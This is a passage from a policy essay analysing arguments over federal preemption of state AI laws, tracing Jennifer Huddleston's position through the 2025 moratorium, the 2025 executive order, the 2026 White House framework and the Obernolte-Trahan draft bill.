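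In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, law professor Hung (2026) makes a broader argument about the same ten-year ban. He bases it on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states and the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. He admits that blocking state laws is not formally commandeering, in which Congress forces states to carry out its policies. But he argues that it raises the same concern in practice when Congress keeps states out of fields they have long governed, such as consumer protection and civil rights, without replacing their laws.

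Hung relies heavily on two Supreme Court cases, but neither quite supports him. One involved a law requiring states that failed to arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste to take ownership of it. The other involved a law requiring local police to run background checks on gun buyers. Both laws forced state or local governments to act, while preemption limits what they can do. The Constitution also gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so the Tenth Amendment does not reserve that power to the states. The airline law also shows that Congress may preempt state rules and leave much of what they covered to the market.

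Hung is more persuasive when he says that courts want clear language before concluding that Congress has displaced states from fields they traditionally regulate. A vague ban on laws "regulating artificial intelligence" could lead to years of litigation over which laws it covers. This argument applies to Huddleston because she supported the ban, but it is much weaker against a statute that sets national rules and overrides state laws that conflict with them.

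### States as places to experiment

The main policy argument for state regulation is that states can try different rules and learn from one another. Sanders and Schneier think states have the advantage of being able to act quickly and adapt rules to local needs. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures will come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set minimum standards for dangers such as threats to national security and let states go further.

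Huddleston accepts that states may be "laboratories of democracy" but says their experiments can have serious economic effects elsewhere. The phrase comes from a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis praised a state's ability to try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Supporters of preemption say AI laws do not meet this condition. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one state's experiment should not be imposed on residents of other states, and a law with no expiration date or required review is not really an experiment.

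This reply works better for some rules than for others. Maine's ban on therapy chatbots is close to a real experiment, because a company can block users in Maine and researchers can compare the state with its neighbors. A state rule on how companies train models would change the product for everyone, so researchers would have no unaffected state to compare. Colorado's Act never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination. Still, other legislatures learned something from watching Colorado struggle with the law, and most backed away from similar bills.

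The argument is awkward for a libertarian, since libertarians usually want power spread out. Some of the strongest Republican opponents of preemption object for this reason. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that Representatives Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Marjorie Taylor Greene regarded a proposed preemption clause as federal overreach. A writer for AEI who has long worked on federalism describes the choice as one between a better democracy and a more efficient business environment, and considers local government more democratic.

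Huddleston reconciles preemption with federalism by treating federalism as a means of protecting free markets and individual choice. If a state uses its authority to restrict people in other states, overriding it can leave people freer, even though the federal government holds that power. She also sees dangers in federal regulation and wants Congress to give agencies narrow authority over specific harms. Her position is consistent but sets a demanding standard. The compliance costs she cites are largely the "mere inefficiency" that her essay called insufficient. To meet her own standard, she has to rely on states' control over outsiders or on her prediction that a patchwork of state laws could "derail or deter potentially lifesaving applications."

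Her solution also depends on how Congress uses its power. A firm that dislikes Colorado's rules can stop doing business in Colorado, but it cannot avoid a bad federal rule without giving up the American market. Even if Congress passes the light-touch law she hopes for, a later Congress could make it stricter, and companies would have no state with looser rules to turn to.

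## The federal law she wants

Huddleston has not drafted a bill, but her writing since 2023 describes one in outline. She set out four principles that year in a post for the Cato Institute:

1. Policymakers should first find out which harms existing law already covers. They should also look for old rules that block useful applications of AI, for example in health care and finance.
2. A federal framework should preempt state and local laws where they would create a disruptive patchwork.
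3. Education is a better answer than regulation to worries about misinformation and deepfakes.
4. Government should set clear limits on its own use of AI, for instance in policing, and remove barriers to uses that would improve its services.

In June 2026, Huddleston reaffirmed all four and added job losses to the worries that education could address.

Her second principle was that preemption should cover "at least" the areas that the federal framework addresses, plus whatever else is necessary to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Her model was home-sharing, where some states have stopped their cities from banning services such as Airbnb but let them keep their ordinances on trash and noise. In the same way, states could not ban AI or regulate it broadly, but they would keep their traditional responsibilities, including decisions about their own use of AI. She would not, however, let a state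 refuse to contract with any company that uses AI, because the state would then be regulating the industry through its purchasing.

In her 2025 comment to the Justice Department, Huddleston adds that federal law should be "a ceiling not a floor." She was writing about data privacy, but the same reasoning applies to AI, because a federal floor would let each state add its own requirements and the patchwork would return. She similarly faulted a 2022 federal privacy bill because it would have left many burdensome state laws in place.

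Huddleston wants existing agencies to enforce the law, with Congress giving them clear, limited powers within their fields. The Department of Transportation can regulate self-driving cars, she writes, but that should not give it power over chatbots just because they can provide traffic information. Her model is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. COPPA gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) specific powers against a specific harm. A broad grant of power over "data" or "AI" would specify neither the powers nor the harm, so her design excludes a general AI regulator.

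She is much less definite about what the federal rules should require. In 2026 she named cybersecurity and government use as areas that may need specific attention, but she proposed no duties for companies. She thinks people in 2026 can predict AI's future no better than people in 1996 could predict the internet's.

### The internet laws she takes as models

In her late-2025 Cato Institute post, Huddleston cites two laws that prevented a patchwork of state and local rules when the internet was new. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws.

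The tax law is the closer precedent for a moratorium because it mainly restricted what states could do. Section 230 is closer to the permanent law she wants because it replaced state liability rules with a federal rule that left companies largely free.

Critics object that the tax law is a poor precedent for the AI moratorium proposed in 2025. O'Donoghue (2025) argues in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* that the tax law dealt with one narrow issue, while the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating an entire sector. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same point but draws a different lesson from Section 230, which Congress passed partly because courts had reached conflicting decisions about websites' liability.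 On this view, Congress should wait until state AI laws actually conflict.

The objection about breadth is sound, and Huddleston does not answer it in her comment or her late-2025 post. The history of Section 230 gives the critics less support, because Congress acted after only a couple of lower-court rulings, well before the states had built up competing bodies of law. That makes it a reasonable example of the early action she recommends.

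### The 2025 moratorium

The first federal attempt was the ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put in their 2025 budget bill. It covered nearly all state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a similar version in the Senate. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied it to federal broadband grants. On paper, the revised version applied to $500 million in new grants, but the Center for American Progress thought states that regulated AI probably risked losing money from the whole $42.5 billion program. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cosponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

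Opposition to preemption is weaker than that vote suggests. Even the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the result to bad drafting and the constraints of a budget bill. It denies that nearly every senator rejects preemption.

Huddleston supported the moratorium. In her comment, she argues that it would have given Congress time to debate AI policy without a costly patchwork forming in the meantime, and that generally applicable laws would have stayed in force. It would also have created no new regulator. But it was broader than the law she wants. She wants states to control their own governments' use of AI, while the Center for American Progress says the moratorium would have stopped legislatures from setting rules on how their own courts use AI to draft opinions. She would also let states update their laws as Utah did when it extended the definition of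 child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The Senate version of the moratorium could have endangered that Utah law because it dropped an exception for criminal laws.

O'Donoghue's main criticism is that the moratorium was "a prohibition, not preemption," because Congress would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones. O'Donoghue notes that even the tobacco industry accepted federal warning labels when it asked Congress to override state regulation in 1965.

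Huddleston replies that general laws against fraud and discrimination would remain, so people would still have some protection, and that the moratorium was meant to be temporary. Preemption that mostly deregulates also has some precedent. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut federal regulation along with state regulation, because Congress had decided competition would serve passengers better.

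Congress had made no such decision about AI in 2025, and Huddleston herself described the moratorium as a chance to hold the debate, though ten years is a long time for one. A moratorium would also have removed much of the pressure on Congress to finish, since companies that already had relief from state laws would have had less reason to accept federal duties in exchange. It could have become permanent, as the Internet Tax Freedom Act's three-year pause did. Huddleston might not mind, since her default is to leave a technology free, but the moratorium would then be the federal policy instead of a way to give Congress time to decide on one.

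### The executive order of December 2025

House leaders next considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Reason reported in early December that Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. With Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed, a separate bill seemed unlikely to get the 60 votes it would need in the Senate. A week later, President Trump signed an executive order instead.

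Huddleston had assessed a leaked draft executive order, which she thought unlikely to be signed. She did not object to having the Justice Department consider suing states, since it already had that power. But she worried about a provision telling the FTC to determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI. She wrote that such laws might threaten free speech, but so would federal decisions about what is true. She also noted that the draft's conditions on broadband money closely resembled the failed legislation, and wrote that making "legislation" by executive order raises concerns under any administration.

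Her objection was consistent with her earlier criticism of an AI order by a Democratic president, Joe Biden. In *White House Overreach on AI*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Huddleston (2024) objected that Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national security crises, to impose requirements on AI developers while Congress was still debating the subject. She warned people not to assume that only presidents they agree with will use such powers. She criticized Biden's order more harshly than the Trump draft, but Biden's order also placed duties on private companies, while the parts of the draft she discussed mostly directed federal agencies.

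She also predicted that an order would achieve little. A later president could revoke it, and it would not change the law unless courts ruled against the states. So far she has been right. A year later no court had struck down a state AI law because of the order, and states had passed more than a hundred new ones, although federal pressure may have discouraged some others.

In the order, the president also asked his advisers to work with Congress on a law preempting state AI rules. According to DC Journal, the request included exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state procurement. Huddleston would also exempt state procurement. The child safety exception could leave much of the patchwork in place, because many differences among state chatbot laws concern age checks and parental control.

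### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations to Congress that the order had called for. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but leave in place general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Under the recommendations, states could not regulate AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate, or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

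The framework comes close to Huddleston's design. It asks Congress to act, leaves general law to the states and proposes few federal duties. A colleague of hers at the Cato Institute welcomed the framework as light-touch but pointed out that one of those duties, age checks, could raise the privacy and free-speech concerns Huddleston has written about.

*Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, published by Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, identifies a more basic flaw in the White House's "undue burden" standard, which would count a state law's burdens on AI but not its benefits. Courts know the phrase from the *Pike* test, which also counts a law's local benefits. Under the White House's version, a modest safety law could fail just because it slowed the use of AI. Huddleston wants the federal law to draw a clear line between state and national matters, but this wording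 would leave judges to draw much of it.

Senator Blackburn had meanwhile released her own 291-page draft. Huddleston criticized it even though it would have set federal rules. In a post for Cato, Kevin Frazier and Huddleston called the draft a "kitchen sink" of regulation. They objected to its broad duty of care for AI developers, its mandatory audits for political bias and its private lawsuits, which they thought small companies could least afford. They also opposed requiring chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human, because they saw no conclusive evidence that the reminders would help.

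### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, large developers would take on federal duties. States would keep their general laws, the right of injured people to sue under common law, and their rules on how people use or deploy AI.

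According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, companies with more than $500 million in revenue that develop the most advanced models would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Each company would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that would receive $100 million a year.

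The draft fits Huddleston's design in several ways. It would be an act of Congress, it targets a defined harm, and it exempts small developers from the heaviest duties. It would fund AI education, as her third principle suggests, and commission a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech. It would also preempt the state rules on models that she considers most harmful.

The draft fits her views less well in other respects. CAISI would become a dedicated AI regulator that could write rules for audits and license auditors, whereas she prefers that existing agencies apply their expertise to particular uses. The three-year limit also conflicts with her preference for lasting legislation. And because states could still regulate the use of AI, the draft would leave in place many of the chatbot and health care rules that matter most to the small firms she worries about.

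Huddleston's June post did not discuss any of this. She called the draft an important moment "regardless of its specifics," because it showed Congress recognized that neither a patchwork nor a series of executive orders was the right approach. She said Cato's technology scholars would analyze the details, and she does not appear to have published her own assessment since.

A longer Cato Institute analysis was cautiously favorable, concluding that the draft seemed to address most safety concerns without a prescriptive system of approval before release. Its main concern was the three-year limit, which could undo the new system just as it was getting established. It also expressed doubt that state rules on the use of AI would affect only the states that passed them, since companies might follow a strict state's rule nationwide.

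Charlie Bullock, who writes about AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, has the opposite worry. He thinks the preemption is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Still, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, largely because a federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and safety plans that states lack the capacity to enforce.

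Bullock's argument depends on how courts would read the words "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, not only how the state describes it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules. By the same logic, a state rule on chatbots that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as a rule on development. He thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, and might preempt many laws on children's use of chatbots.

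So the same clause could preempt too little for Cato's analysts or too much for Bullock, depending on how judges read it. If Bullock is right about the courts, the draft would give Huddleston more of what she wants than its summary suggests.

Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subject. Huddleston has not replied to him, but her second principle is broader. It allows preemption wherever a patchwork of state laws would be disruptive, with or without a federal rule on the subject. Her argument that rules on model development affect people in other states also applies to all such rules, whatever harm they target. But it does not address Bullock's political objection that it makes no sense to override child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in a bill that offers no child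 safety rules in return.

### Whether existing law is enough

Huddleston's proposal depends on generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, discrimination and deception. If these laws already cover most of the harm that AI can do, Congress can preempt AI-specific state laws with little loss of protection. She writes that generally applicable laws can handle "many of the most pressing AI concerns," because in many cases the problem is the bad actor using the technology.

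Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law is enough, then telling judges that existing law does not apply to it. The article's best example is the litigation over chatbots and suicide, in which the plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. The developers respond that a chatbot is a service, so product liability does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to people who turn to a chatbot for therapy. If courts accept both defenses, general law will leave a serious gap.

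Cases in which a person asks a chatbot for help and comes to harm are difficult for Huddleston because there may be no malicious user. The person is not misusing the chatbot as a fraudster does, so a law aimed at malicious users would not address the harm.

Huddleston's closest reply is in her post with Frazier on Blackburn's draft. They write that labs should be accountable for "knowingly releasing flawed tools," that existing law probably allows this already, and that state attorneys general have broad powers against unfair and deceptive practices. They would clarify how existing law applies before adding to it. But they also object to holding developers liable for defective design, arguing that AI models behave unpredictably and are unlike cars. That would leave an injured family little legal recourse when a company was careless but did not know of the flaw. The post does not discuss the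 pending chatbot cases.

Huddleston's suggestion that states clarify their laws could also conflict with the White House framework. As Just Security reads it, a general law loses its protection from preemption if a state amends it to single out AI. A state that revised its product liability law to say that chatbots are products might lose that clarification. Congress could fix this by expressly protecting such amendments. The Obernolte-Trahan draft largely avoids the problem by limiting preemption to development.

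Just Security also cites nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states as evidence that legislators consider existing law insufficient, but those legislators may have misjudged what existing law covers. The chatbot cases are better evidence because judges will have to decide what it covers.

### The prospects in the new Congress

Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026. Industry, civil society and labor groups had opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

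The November elections made a light-touch law less likely. Juan Londoño, a colleague of Huddleston's, writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He sees this as an opening for a moderate law. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he responded to a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and insisted that a federal framework must preempt state law to do any good. These are Londoño's views, though his position on preemption is close to Huddleston's.

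The public debate has moved little. At a December 2 panel described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption. The advocate, Alan Butler, leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Huddleston largely agrees about presidents, so she wants Congress to preempt those laws.

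The law Huddleston wants would need votes from both parties. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. A bill that overrides state laws and requires little of companies would struggle to get 60 votes in the Senate, and one that requires a lot of them would risk a veto. The most likely law is therefore a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed, with more federal duties and less preemption than Huddleston has called for.
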